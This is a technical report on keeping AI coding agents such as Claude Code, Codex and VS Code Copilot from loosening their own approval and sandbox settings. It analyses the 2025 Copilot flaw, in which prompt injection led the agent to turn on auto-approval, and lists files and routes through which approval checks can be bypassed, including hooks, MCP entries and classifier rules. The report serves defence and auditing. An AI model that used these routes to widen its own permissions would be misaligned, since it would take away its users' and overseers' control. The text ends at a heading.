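# Keeping an AI agent's approval settings out of the agent's own reach

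## How approval settings work and why an agent must not control them

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as those for editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its input, carries out the actions specified in the reply and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are harnesses for programmers, and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has agents built in. A wrong command can delete work or leak data, so a harness can stop before an action and ask a person to approve it. An approval setting is any stored value that determines which actions need this approval.

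People loosen these settings often, mostly to have fewer interruptions. The danger lies in an agent that can loosen them too.

### One tool call, from request to execution

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the model's next step is to run the tests with `npm test`. The model's reply contains a structured block with an identifier, a tool name and the tool's input. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer's own code must then extract these fields and run the tool, so the tests don't run until it does. Joshi (2026) calls the reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions that draws mainly on a harness Joshi built.

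The harness now compares the request with its saved rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rule in Claude Code: deny rules block a call, ask rules force a prompt, and allow rules let the call run without one. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match. If no rule matches `npm test`, the outcome depends on the current mode. The default mode prompts on the first use of a tool, while `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly every prompt. If the user chooses "Yes, don't ask again" at the prompt, Claude Code saves an allow rule for that command in that project. The next time the model requests `npm test`, the harness finds the rule and runs the tests without a prompt.

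Everything after the model's reply is ordinary software. The program compares the request with some strings and the name of a mode, then takes one branch or the other. Codex keeps its equivalent values in a file called `config.toml`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the approval policy there can be `untrusted` (ask before any command outside a trusted set), `on-request` (ask before going beyond a set boundary) or `never`. The comparison gives the same result whether the user typed `never` into the file, a colleague committed it, or the agent added it with the same edit tool it uses on source code, so whoever can write the value controls the check. This caused a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, and *Takedown* (2025) describes a coding agent whose approval configuration was in project files that could be overwritten.

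### Why an agent might write such a value

One route is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. For a coding agent, the injected text can appear in a source file, a web page or the output of a tool. Programmers fixed a similar confusion of data with commands in databases because a database engine handles the two differently, but a language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully preventable, and wants designers to limit the damage with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

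An agent could change its own approval settings even without an attacker. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and an agent trying to finish a task could work around a block by editing the rule that caused it.

### Where the settings lie

Harnesses commonly read settings from three places. Project settings, which VS Code calls workspace settings, sit in the project folder and often travel with the repository. User settings belong to one person's account and apply to all their projects. Managed settings come from an administrator, and ordinary users cannot override them. Claude Code splits project settings into two kinds. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists the file names below, and other Anthropic documentation explains who creates each file.

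| Settings | Where Claude Code keeps them | Who creates them |
|---|---|---|
| Project, shared | `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder | The project's developers, often before the user arrives |
| Project, local | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder | The user, or Claude Code for the user |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The user, or Claude Code for the user |
| Managed | A file or policy on each machine, or a central server | The organization |

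When settings conflict, Claude Code gives managed settings the highest priority, followed by command-line options, local project settings, shared project settings and user settings. A value in the project folder, where the agent works, therefore overrides the one in the user's own file, unless the harness does not accept that setting from a project. But a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. Anthropic's *Managed settings* also mentions a few security-sensitive cases in which a stricter value from a lower level still applies despite the administrator's.

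A repository from a stranger may already contain permissive settings. Folder trust, the user's recorded decision to let a project's own configuration take effect, addresses this. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, VS Code opens an untrusted folder in a restricted mode that also disables agents. Under Joshi's version of the rule, nothing a folder's files declare may run or grant rights until the user trusts that folder.

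A person trusts a folder as it is at that moment, but the agent starts writing to it afterwards. If trust applies to the whole folder, it also covers any permissive setting the agent adds later. Joshi's safer option concerns hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. It ties trust in a hook to a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved configuration, so that a change to the configuration requires a new decision. The hash does not cover the script that the configuration names, a gap that Joshi lists as unresolved.

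### Approvals and sandboxes

Approval settings determine whether an action may run without a person's consent. A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files and networks a process can reach once it runs. The sandbox still confines a harmful command that a user approves by mistake, but a command can ruin the project without leaving the sandbox.

In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while permission rules control the built-in file tools. Anthropic cautions that a deny rule on a file stops the built-in tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but does not stop a script that opens the file itself. Keeping a settings file out of an agent's reach therefore takes both a deny rule for the built-in tools and a sandbox for scripts run from the shell.

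Approval prompts and sandboxing also depend on each other. When sandboxing is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, because the sandbox's limits take the place of approval. The list of folders the sandbox leaves writable therefore works as an approval setting, even if it isn't called one.

### The principle

An agent's write scope is everything it can change without a person's approval. It must not include any value that can reduce the approvals required.

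"Reduce approvals" needs care, because it does not mean fewer prompts. Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` that never prompts, and it is a strict one: it refuses every tool that nobody has approved in advance. What matters is the set of actions that can run without consent. Let *c* stand for all the stored values that the harness and the sandbox consult, and F(*c*) for the set of actions that run unasked under those values. Take any action in F(*c*) and call the values it leaves behind *c′*. The principle requires

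F(*c′*) ⊆ F(*c*).

If this holds for every *c*, then by induction no chain of unapproved actions can leave the agent with more freedom than it had at the start. If it fails for even one action, the agent may be able to gain more freedom, since that action can change the settings to allow a second write that previously needed approval.

The condition restricts only changes that can enlarge F. An agent may add a deny rule to its own settings, because that can only shrink F. It may not add a writable folder to its sandbox, even if the approval policy stays the same, because commands that used to need consent would then run without it. It may propose a new allow rule for a person to accept, because the write scope by definition excludes changes that a person approves. More values can enlarge F than most users would guess, including some that no settings menu shows.

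Recent work on agents states the same requirement. Joshi wants every saved grant to go only into a file that the model cannot write to in any mode, and reports that tests of this passed, though they covered a single harness and were run by its builder. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language and a formally verified core for authorizing agents' actions, assumes that the agent "may not change policy, register values or issue approvals". Its proofs therefore hold only where somebody has already secured the settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that without such protection, an agent's configuration may change between calls, so a permission granted under one configuration may be used under another. One remedy it outlines is to bind an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, so that any change voids them.

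### The reference monitor

Computer security faced this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's findings on the problem. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a legitimate user who writes hostile programs and "can simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". An agent that edits its own approval settings does the same thing to its harness.

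Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In an agent, the tool call is the attempt, the harness is the monitor, and the rules and the mode determine which operations are permitted. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

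The table must be tamper-proof, as must the program that reads it. Changing a cell from "ask" to "allow" has the same effect as deleting the line of code that requests approval. Anderson's wording suggests this too. The monitor limits a program to the uses authorized "by an external authority", and a footnote adds that descriptors, the stored words that record a program's rights, are "normally not available to the program making the reference". An approval setting is a descriptor in this sense, and the principle above turns what the footnote describes as normal into a rule.

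Harnesses do less well on the "always invoked" requirement. *Kairos* (2026) argues for a monitor on the host machine because one at the level of tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares. When the harness approves `npm test`, it has checked only the command, and the test script can then write to any file the operating system allows. Some tool calls never pass through the user's harness. Anthropic runs certain searches and code executions on its own servers, several in a row, without involving the application.

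The third requirement is the furthest from being met. Anderson rejected a commercial operating system of the day partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. A harness that decides whether a shell command is harmless has to parse the command exactly as the shell will, and Microsoft describes its own parsing as best-effort. Joshi made exact parsing a rule and found that their own harness broke it. Guarding a fixed set of settings files is a much smaller job than judging arbitrary commands, although renamed folders and links complicate it, so this part of the harness has the best chance of meeting Anderson's standard.

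### The confused deputy

The reference monitor concept explains why the settings need protection, but not how an honest program comes to damage them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a nearly true story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

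The compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. An agent has the same problem when a stranger's text names the settings file as the file to edit. That file is in the project folder, which the user has given the agent permission to edit.

Hardy objected to having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because other files were sensitive too and someone would have to change the compiler for every new one. Harnesses that block writes to a list of known settings files have the same problem. Hardy preferred capabilities, in which the caller hands the program a token that both identifies one file and authorizes writing to it. That works for a compiler, which can keep two tokens apart. David C argues that a language model cannot reliably keep instructions apart in the same way, and calls it an "inherently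 confusable deputy". The remaining option is to take the dangerous authority away from the model altogether.

### Discretionary and mandatory control

Ordinary file permissions will not stop an agent from changing its own approval settings. They are a form of discretionary access control, which lets a file's owner decide who may use it. An agent normally runs under its user's account, so the operating system treats it as the owner of the user's settings and lets it change them.

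In mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, and those subject to them cannot change them. Course notes from Rutgers University trace these models to the problem behind Anderson's report, which was that the Defense Department could not accept a system in which anyone able to read a Top Secret file could make it readable by everyone. In its glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the policy as barring a program or user with access to information from, among other things, "changing the rules governing access control". This is the closest official wording to the principle that an agent must not control its own approval settings.

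The same definition permits exceptions for trusted subjects. A harness needs one because it has to write the new rule on the user's behalf when they click "don't ask again". So a workable design makes approval settings mandatory for the agent but lets the user change them. Managed settings are mandatory for the user too.

### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

Vendors do not treat an instruction forbidding the agent to change its settings as protection, although adding one would be a simpler remedy. Anthropic notes that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows, and Microsoft writes that they "aren't enforcement".

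Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured the gap on a related task. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access and prohibited deletion, while other text urged it to delete files. Across 7,500 trials with 15 models, the models still issued the delete call in 1.76 percent of cases. The prohibition helps, since Leong found that the failure largely disappears under restrictive prompts and rated 14 of the 15 models resistant. The deletions were simulated, and the figure does not estimate how often agents would rewrite their settings. Still, a small rate matters more for settings than for most actions, because a successful write stays in place and removes the checks on later actions.

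Leong also tested a monitor outside the model, which accepted only signed records and confined each deletion to an authorized folder. In 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside the authorized folder was deleted, despite 83 attempts. Leong describes this as a test that fixed checks work as written, so it provides little evidence of how they would withstand a determined attacker. The monitor also did not stop an agent with valid authority from being talked into deleting files inside the authorized folder, which happened in 31 of 42 trials. Locked settings likewise stop an agent from widening its permissions but not from misusing the ones it has.

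Enforcing rules from outside the agent usually involves a tradeoff. *Kairos* observes that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because it cannot determine what the user intended. This tradeoff is minor for approval settings, because an agent seldom needs to change them to finish a task. When a user does want a new allow rule, the harness can show the change and wait for the user to click.

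## The 2025 GitHub Copilot flaw and its repair

In the summer of 2025, the GitHub Copilot agent in VS Code could turn off its own approval prompts without anyone clicking to allow it. Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and its agent mode edits files and runs commands from a chat panel in the editor. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws. It is a good model case because each part of the program worked roughly as its developers intended. The edit tool saved files and the editor applied its settings, and the harm came from the combination of the two.

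### The conditions that had to hold together

Copilot's agent could write to project files without asking. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the edit tool saved each change before VS Code let the user review it and choose to keep or undo it, so clicking "keep" did nothing. This was deliberate, because the agent works through several files step by step. It is reasonable for source code, since a bad edit usually does no harm until somebody runs the program, and the user can undo it before then.

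VS Code reloads its settings after every change to the settings file, so a new value took effect immediately, before the user could review the edit.

The VS Code setting `chat.tools.autoApprove` turned on auto-approval for every tool, including the one that runs shell commands. VS Code read this setting from the project folder's settings file, which the agent could edit.

The agent also read text that its user had not written, such as bug reports and web pages, which exposed it to prompt injection. GitHub found in tests that text in a tool's output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, into doing something other than what the user had asked.

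A single edit expanded F(*c*), the set of actions that run without asking the user, to include every tool the agent had. Before the edit, F(*c*) contained only editing project files and a few standard tools such as reading.

### Which single change would have broken the chain

This kind of attack needed all four conditions, so removing any one would have stopped it. The possible changes differ in which other attacks they would still allow.

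| Condition | Change that removes it | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads untrusted text | Give it only material that the user trusts | The agent loosens its own settings to get a task done |
| The agent writes settings files without asking | Hold each such edit until the user approves it | The user approves without reading, or a shell command writes the file instead |
| A project settings file can turn on auto-approval | Accept the value only from user or managed settings | The agent changes another setting that starts a program, or writes to the user settings |
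| The change takes effect at once | Apply a new value only after the user confirms it | The agent makes harmful changes to settings that need no confirmation |

Keeping untrusted text away from the agent is the least practical of these, because reading bug reports, documentation and other people's code is much of what users want it for.

Holding edits to every settings file would have prevented the most harm, because it would have stopped two variants that did not use the auto-approval setting. In one, found by GitHub's own researcher, the agent edited the user settings, outside the project, which changed how VS Code started an MCP server. In the other, under which The Hacker News (2025) lists CVE-2025-53773, an altered editor setting determines which program the editor runs. A rule that project settings cannot turn on auto-approval would have stopped neither variant.

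However, that guard fails if it misses a single relevant file or a single way of writing to one. Restricting which files can control the setting is a narrower but more reliable protection. If VS Code ignores `chat.tools.autoApprove` in a project file, it doesn't matter who wrote the value there or with which tool. A careful design would therefore include both protections.

Two protections that GitHub recommends would have helped only partly. VS Code's restricted mode for untrusted folders protects someone inspecting a stranger's repository, but not someone working in their own trusted project whose agent opens a hostile web page. Running the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment, limits what commands can reach once the approval prompts are off, but it does not prevent the agent from turning off the prompts.

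### The official record

Johann Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. *GitHub Copilot* also credits Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with finding it, and reports that Microsoft was already tracking the issue and fixed it in its August security updates. Microsoft published its advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), on August 12 and acknowledged all three in it. The CVE Program's record of the same title (2025) shows that the flaw's CVE number was reserved on July 9.

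Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. An attacker needs no account on the machine and no unusual conditions, and a successful attack can seriously damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the victim's data. The user must first do something that Microsoft describes only as triggering the payload, which could be as little as asking the agent to look at a file. "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location, since the code runs on the victim's computer.

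Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the advisory and rated exploitation "less likely". The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reported no known exploitation in its entry in the CVE Program's record. It judged the attack hard to automate but rated the technical impact "total", meaning that a successful attacker gains full control.

The record can mislead readers about which product is affected. It lists only Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12, which has the fix. GitHub describes the flaw in VS Code, which is a separate program. A scanner that compares installed software with this record would flag an old copy of Visual Studio but miss an old copy of VS Code. The record also gives VS Code users no version number to check against.

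Microsoft filed the flaw under command injection, the category for programs that build a command from outside input without neutralizing special characters in it. The usual repair, filtering or escaping those characters, would not have helped here because the new setting was valid and VS Code read it correctly. The program lacked a check on who may change the setting. A developer who searches the CVE catalogue for agents that can edit their own permissions could easily overlook this entry.

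### What the August update changed

Microsoft did not document what the August repair changed. Its advisory lists the fixed version of Visual Studio and links to the program's general release notes.

Even less information is available for VS Code. Version 1.103 came out on August 7, five days before the advisory. Microsoft mentions neither the flaw nor any guard on edits to settings in the chat and MCP sections of its release notes, *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025). It does say that when someone changes an MCP server's configuration, VS Code now asks the user to trust the server before starting it again. Microsoft presents this as a companion to a new option that starts such servers automatically, not as a security fix. The agent can still write the change, but the prompt interrupts the variant that GitHub's researcher found because the changed server now starts only after the user responds.

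GitHub also reports a repair, without giving a version, that stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace in VS Code. This keeps the edit tool from changing the user settings, but it doesn't protect the project's own settings file, which is inside the workspace. GitHub adds that a confirmation step before edits to sensitive files was coming to VS Code and was already available in Insiders, its preview edition.

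The confirmation appeared in the release notes for the regular edition on September 11, thirty days after the advisory. Microsoft may have shipped a narrower fix for VS Code in August and left it out of the notes, which is common practice with security fixes, but these documents don't show what protected VS Code users during those thirty days. Version 1.104 is the sensible minimum to require because it is the first with a documented guard on the write.

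### What VS Code 1.104 added

Microsoft calls version 1.104 the August 2025 release, but it came out a month after the August security updates. The release notes, Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), cover several changes to approvals.

The part of the repair that restricts writes makes the agent ask before it edits sensitive files. By default, these are common system folders, dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot) and anything outside the workspace. Users can adjust the list with file patterns in a setting called `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`. The default very probably covers the project settings file. The notes do not name that file, but its folder, `.vscode`, begins with a dot, and the notes give configuration files as an example of what an agent might damage. The agent can still edit ordinary source files without a prompt for every edit.

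Microsoft calls the confirmation an "additional layer of safety", and GitHub (2025) uses the same phrase in its announcement of the release. Neither company presents it as the repair for CVE-2025-53773, although it removes one of the conditions the attack needed.

The list of patterns is also an approval setting. If a project file can change it, a user who approves one edit to that file without noticing what it does could let the agent exempt other files from confirmation. The guard therefore depends on the user reading that first prompt carefully. It also depends on the list being complete, and The Hacker News describes a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-64660, that worked through a different workspace configuration file.

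Version 1.104 did less to limit who could turn on global auto-approval, which had been an experimental setting since version 1.99. Microsoft renamed the setting from `chat.tools.autoApprove` to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and deliberately did not carry over the old values, so everyone who wanted the mode had to turn it on again. This cancelled every existing grant, including those that users had made by accident and any that an agent had written. But an agent that can write the old name into a file can also write the new one, so the rename does not limit who can grant the permission in future.

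Microsoft added a warning that appears the first time global auto-approval is about to take effect and lets the user back out. It had seen people enable the setting "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some believed they needed it before they could auto-approve terminal commands, which was never true. The warning and the setting's clearer name are both meant to help users understand what they are enabling.

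Microsoft designed the warning for people who change the setting themselves, but it also helps when an agent changes it. The change would no longer take effect at once, because a user who has never turned on global auto-approval would see an unexpected warning and could refuse. Someone who has already accepted the warning has less protection. Microsoft doesn't say whether accepting it in one project also counts for the next. If it does, an agent could later turn the mode back on without a new warning, and users who had tried the mode and switched it off would be the most exposed.

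Version 1.104 also tightened the separate approval rules for terminal commands. These rules take effect only after the user opts in from a menu in the chat panel, so a value in a settings file is not enough by itself. This comes closer to a limit on authority than the rename does, though again only until the user opts in. VS Code also began to show which rule had let a command run, so the user can notice a rule they never made. When a user saves a new rule, the editor may suggest a narrow one, such as `npm test` instead of all `npm` commands. It also warns when the agent wants to fetch content from the internet with a shell command, because such content often carries injected instructions.

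### Whether a project can still turn on global auto-approval

Microsoft's documentation does not identify a version from which project settings could no longer turn on `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`. The current guide, *Manage approvals and permissions*, describes the setting as removing prompts in every workspace. That suggests a user setting, since a value in one project's file would normally affect only that project. The *AI settings reference* adds that the setting is off by default and that it "disables critical security protections". Neither page specifies which settings files may contain it, and the release notes for version 1.104 don't either.

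VS Code now runs Copilot sessions in a newer harness. Microsoft explains that this harness copies approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from user settings but not from workspace settings, so a project file can't pass such approvals to it. This suggests a similar restriction on global auto-approval, but the rule does not mention that setting. The older harness remains available until February 2027 and keeps approvals at workspace level where it supports them.

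The source code would show whether a project file can still turn on global auto-approval. VS Code's developers declare a scope for each setting, and a setting with application scope takes effect only from the user's own settings. Anyone who relies on this protection should check the declaration in the version they run. Until then, they should assume that a project file can turn on auto-approval and that the only safeguards are the prompt before edits to the file and the first-use warning. Whatever the setting's scope, an organization can use a policy listed in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* to turn it off and prevent users from turning it back on.

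## List everything that can raise the agent's autonomy

Guarding one setting would not have fully fixed the Copilot flaw, because two variants of the attack used other settings. A designer or auditor therefore needs a full list before deciding what to protect. An item belongs on the list if changing it could enlarge F(*c*), the set of actions that run without anyone's consent.

### The inventory

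The table covers eleven kinds of item. Most of the locations come from vendors' documentation, mainly Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and Microsoft's settings reference. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) gives the locations for two other coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source Aider.

| Item | What it changes | When it takes effect | Where products keep it |
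|---|---|---|---|
| Mode setting | The outcome for actions that no rule covers | Usually at the next session; at once for VS Code's global switch | Claude Code: `permissions.defaultMode`; Codex: `approval_policy`; VS Code: `chat.permissions.default`, `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` |
| Allow rules | Whether a given command, file or web address needs a prompt | From the next matching action, and in later sessions if saved | Claude Code: settings files, with rules saved from a prompt in `.claude/settings.local.json`; Codex: rules under `.codex`; VS Code: `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove` and similar |
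| Hooks | Which commands the harness runs by itself | At a set moment, such as the start of a session | Claude Code: settings files; Codex: `hooks.json` or `config.toml`; VS Code: places listed in `chat.hookFilesLocations` |
| MCP server entries | Which programs the harness starts to supply tools | When the harness starts the server | Claude Code: `.mcp.json`; Codex: `config.toml` |
| Editor task files | Which commands the editor runs | When the user opens the folder, for tasks set to do so | VS Code: `.vscode/tasks.json` |
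| Extra writable folders | Where the agent may write | At launch, or when the user adds one | Claude Code: `additionalDirectories`; Codex: `writable_roots`; VS Code: `allowWrite` in the sandbox settings |
| Sandbox switches | What a command can reach, and sometimes whether it needs a prompt | For commands that run after the harness reads the new value | Claude Code: `sandbox.enabled`; Codex: `sandbox_mode`; VS Code: `chat.agent.sandbox.enabled` |
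| Environment variables | Where the harness looks for settings, or which features it turns on | When the harness starts | Shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`; Codex reads `CODEX_HOME` |
| Start-up flags | The mode, rules or sandbox for one session | At launch | Launch scripts, shell aliases and automated build files |
| Text that an automatic reviewer reads | What the reviewing model accepts | When the harness next loads the text | Claude Code: `CLAUDE.md` and the `autoMode` settings; Codex: `[auto_review].policy` |
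| Other agents' settings | Any of the above, for another agent | When that agent next reads them | `.claude`, `.codex`, `.gemini/settings.json`, `.aider.conf.yml` |

Some of these items raise autonomy in unexpected ways. Turning on a sandbox can raise it because VS Code then approves the agent's commands automatically, as Claude Code does by default. In Codex, according to OpenAI, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt.

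Deleting text can also raise autonomy. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users can add their own blocking rules to the classifier's list, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a list without the entry `"$defaults"` replaces the built-in one. Deleting that entry can therefore remove the built-in blocks on force pushes and production deployments. An auditor should check how deletions from each file, as well as additions, could raise autonomy.

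The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions that a project gives the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against force pushes, which makes the classifier stricter. The documentation doesn't specify how much a permissive sentence would loosen it. But Anthropic has the classifier ignore `autoMode` rules in project files because a repository could otherwise supply its own allow rules, and a repository can also include its own `CLAUDE.md`. In auto mode, the agent can also edit `CLAUDE.md` without review, so it is safer to put the file on the list.

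An agent that can run shell commands might start a second agent with more permissive start-up flags. Claude Code's classifier has blocked such launches by default since version 2.1.195. Changing an environment variable can also bypass protection on a settings folder. For example, Codex looks for its user settings in the folder set by `CODEX_HOME`, so protecting `~/.codex` does little if the agent can change that variable.

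An audit that checks one product's files at a time will miss some settings that can raise the agent's autonomy. Claude Code's VS Code extension takes its starting mode from VS Code's user settings, if the user has set one there. VS Code also has a switch that bypasses all permission checks for Claude agents.

The model's network address may also belong on the list. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes CVE-2026-21852, a Claude Code flaw that let a project's configuration redirect all traffic, including login tokens, to another server. The flaw mainly leaks data, but if the reviewing model's requests go to the same address, whoever runs the server can also supply the reviewer's verdicts.

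### Settings that run code

Hooks, MCP server entries and editor tasks belong on the list, though they are easy to leave out because they contain no approval values. Each one specifies a command that the harness or the editor will start by itself. The model doesn't request this command through a tool call, so the harness's check on tool calls doesn't apply. Claude Code's sandbox covers only the agent's shell commands, so it doesn't confine this command either.

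Attackers have already used these settings. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The worm was ordinary malware and did not need an AI model to spread. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it added a start-of-session hook to Claude Code's project settings and a VS Code task that ran when the project folder was opened. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) reports that the worm also searched for the settings of several other agents, including Gemini CLI, Codex and Aider.

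The damage is harder to undo because such settings take effect after a delay. A hook added in one session runs in the next, after the user has closed the first. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that responders must inspect and rebuild the start-up configuration, because clearing the conversation or replacing the model is not enough.

Two settings that both start a program may also get different checks. OpenAI states that Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, even in a trusted project. Datadog Security Labs found that MCP servers get no such second review. Once the user trusts the project, Codex starts the servers in its configuration before the first prompt. In Claude Code, a project's hooks could once run before the trust dialog appeared (CVE-2025-59536). *Takedown* found that another agent could edit the file containing its own MCP start commands.

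Codex's review has the gap Joshi noted, so the script a hook runs needs its own entry in the inventory. A script inside `.codex` shares that folder's protection, but the agent can probably edit one in an ordinary source folder.

Some hooks can also approve tool calls. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call can return "allow" and skip the approval prompt, although deny and ask rules still apply. According to Anthropic, add-ons called mods can approve even a call that a deny rule blocks, if the machine has no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login.

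### The test

Let *A* be the set of everything that can reduce approvals, which is the finished inventory. Let *W* be the agent's write scope. The test is that the two sets must not overlap:

*W* ∩ *A* = ∅.

If *A* is complete, passing the test means that no unapproved write by the agent can enlarge F(*c*). The test also forbids harmless changes, such as adding a deny rule, but it lets an auditor compare two lists of files instead of working out the effect of every possible edit. Harnesses usually grant write access to whole files, so a file belongs in *A* if it contains even one approval value.

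*W* depends on the mode. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, it includes most of the working folder, except for the protected paths. In auto mode, the classifier decides on writes to protected paths without a person's approval, so by a strict reading these paths are in *W* too. *W* can also grow during a session. When Claude Code asks about an edit to its `.claude` folder, the user can choose to allow all further edits there until the session ends. An auditor should work out *W* for the loosest state that people use.

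The list also includes files that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex makes a project's `.codex` folder read-only when it exists as a directory. If a project has no such folder, the auditor has to check whether the agent can create one.

Adding a writable folder can bring other projects' settings into *W*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes the company's own setup, includes a sample configuration that makes the whole `~/development` folder writable. The documented protection covers a `.codex` folder directly inside each writable folder. The documentation doesn't cover the `.codex` folders of projects further down, so anyone who copies this setup should test whether those are protected too.

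### What the agent can cause other programs to write

An agent that can't edit a settings file directly can still change it by editing a test script that writes to it. *W* therefore has to include what the agent can cause other programs to write.

The search starts with *W*₀, the set of files that the agent's own tools can change without approval. Some programs, such as test suites, build scripts and package installers, run without approval and take their code or commands from those files. Everything these programs can write also belongs in the set. The larger set may contain instructions for still more programs, so this step repeats until the set stops growing.

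In symbols, let P(*X*) be the programs that run without approval and take code or commands from the files in *X*, and let w(*p*) be what program *p* can write. The wider set *W*\* is the smallest set *X* that contains *W*₀ and satisfies

w(*p*) ⊆ *X* for every *p* in P(*X*).

The test then becomes *W*\* ∩ *A* = ∅.

The Mini Shai-Hulud worm shows why the wider set matters. Package code changed the agents' settings, so a guard on the agent's edit tool would not have stopped it. Agents install packages all the time, and Claude Code's auto mode by default allows installing any dependency that the project's own files declare.

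Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code's classifier read `autoMode` rules from `.claude/settings.local.json`, which later documentation lists as a protected path. Anthropic stopped this partly because a local tool or build step could write to the file.

A sandbox keeps *W*\* small by limiting w(*p*), so a sandboxed test script can write only where the sandbox permits. Without a sandbox, one test script that the agent can edit and run without asking extends *W*\* to everything the user's account can write.

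Developers who run the agent's code in their own terminal approve the run but not any change it makes to the settings, and there is no neat way to classify these runs. Counting them would put the whole user account in *W*\* for almost every coding agent, but leaving them out would hide a real route to higher autonomy. An auditor can record the overlap as a known risk, and a team that doesn't accept that risk can run project code in a container.

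### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses two agents in the same project, one daily and one occasionally. The daily agent may edit any file in the project folder without asking, and no paths are protected. Its sandbox confines its shell commands to that folder, but the harness starts MCP servers with the user's full permissions and restarts them without asking when their configuration entries change.

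| Item | Where it is | In *W* at first | In *W* after the mode setting moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode setting | Project settings, then user settings | Yes | No |
| Allow rules | Project settings | Yes | Yes |
| Start-of-session hook | Project settings | Yes | Yes |
| MCP server entry | Project folder | Yes | Yes |
| Editor task | Project folder | Yes | Yes |
| Extra writable folders | User settings | No | No |
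| Sandbox switch | User settings | No | No |
| Environment variables | Shell start-up file in the home folder | No | No |
| Start-up flags | Launch script in the project folder | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer's instructions | Project folder | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent's settings | Project folder | Yes | Yes |
| **Overlaps with *A*** | | **8** | **7** |

Moving only the mode setting removes one of the eight overlaps. The launch script could still set the same mode with a flag, which would override the value in the user settings.

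With the wider set, moving the mode setting to the user settings achieves nothing, because all eleven items are in *W*\* both before and after the move. The agent can change the MCP server entry, and the harness then starts a program that can write anywhere in the user's account, including the user settings.

The number of overlaps is therefore a poor measure of risk. If the developer protected everything except the MCP server entry, *W* would contain one item from the list and *W*\* would still contain all eleven. The items that start programs outside the sandbox should come first, because any one of them can expose all the others.

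Claude Code's protected paths would remove most of the direct overlaps. They include `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.mcp.json` and the common shell start-up files. In `acceptEdits` mode, where a person decides on edits to those paths, three of the eleven items could remain in *W*: the launch script, `CLAUDE.md` and the second agent's settings.

### Two agents in one project

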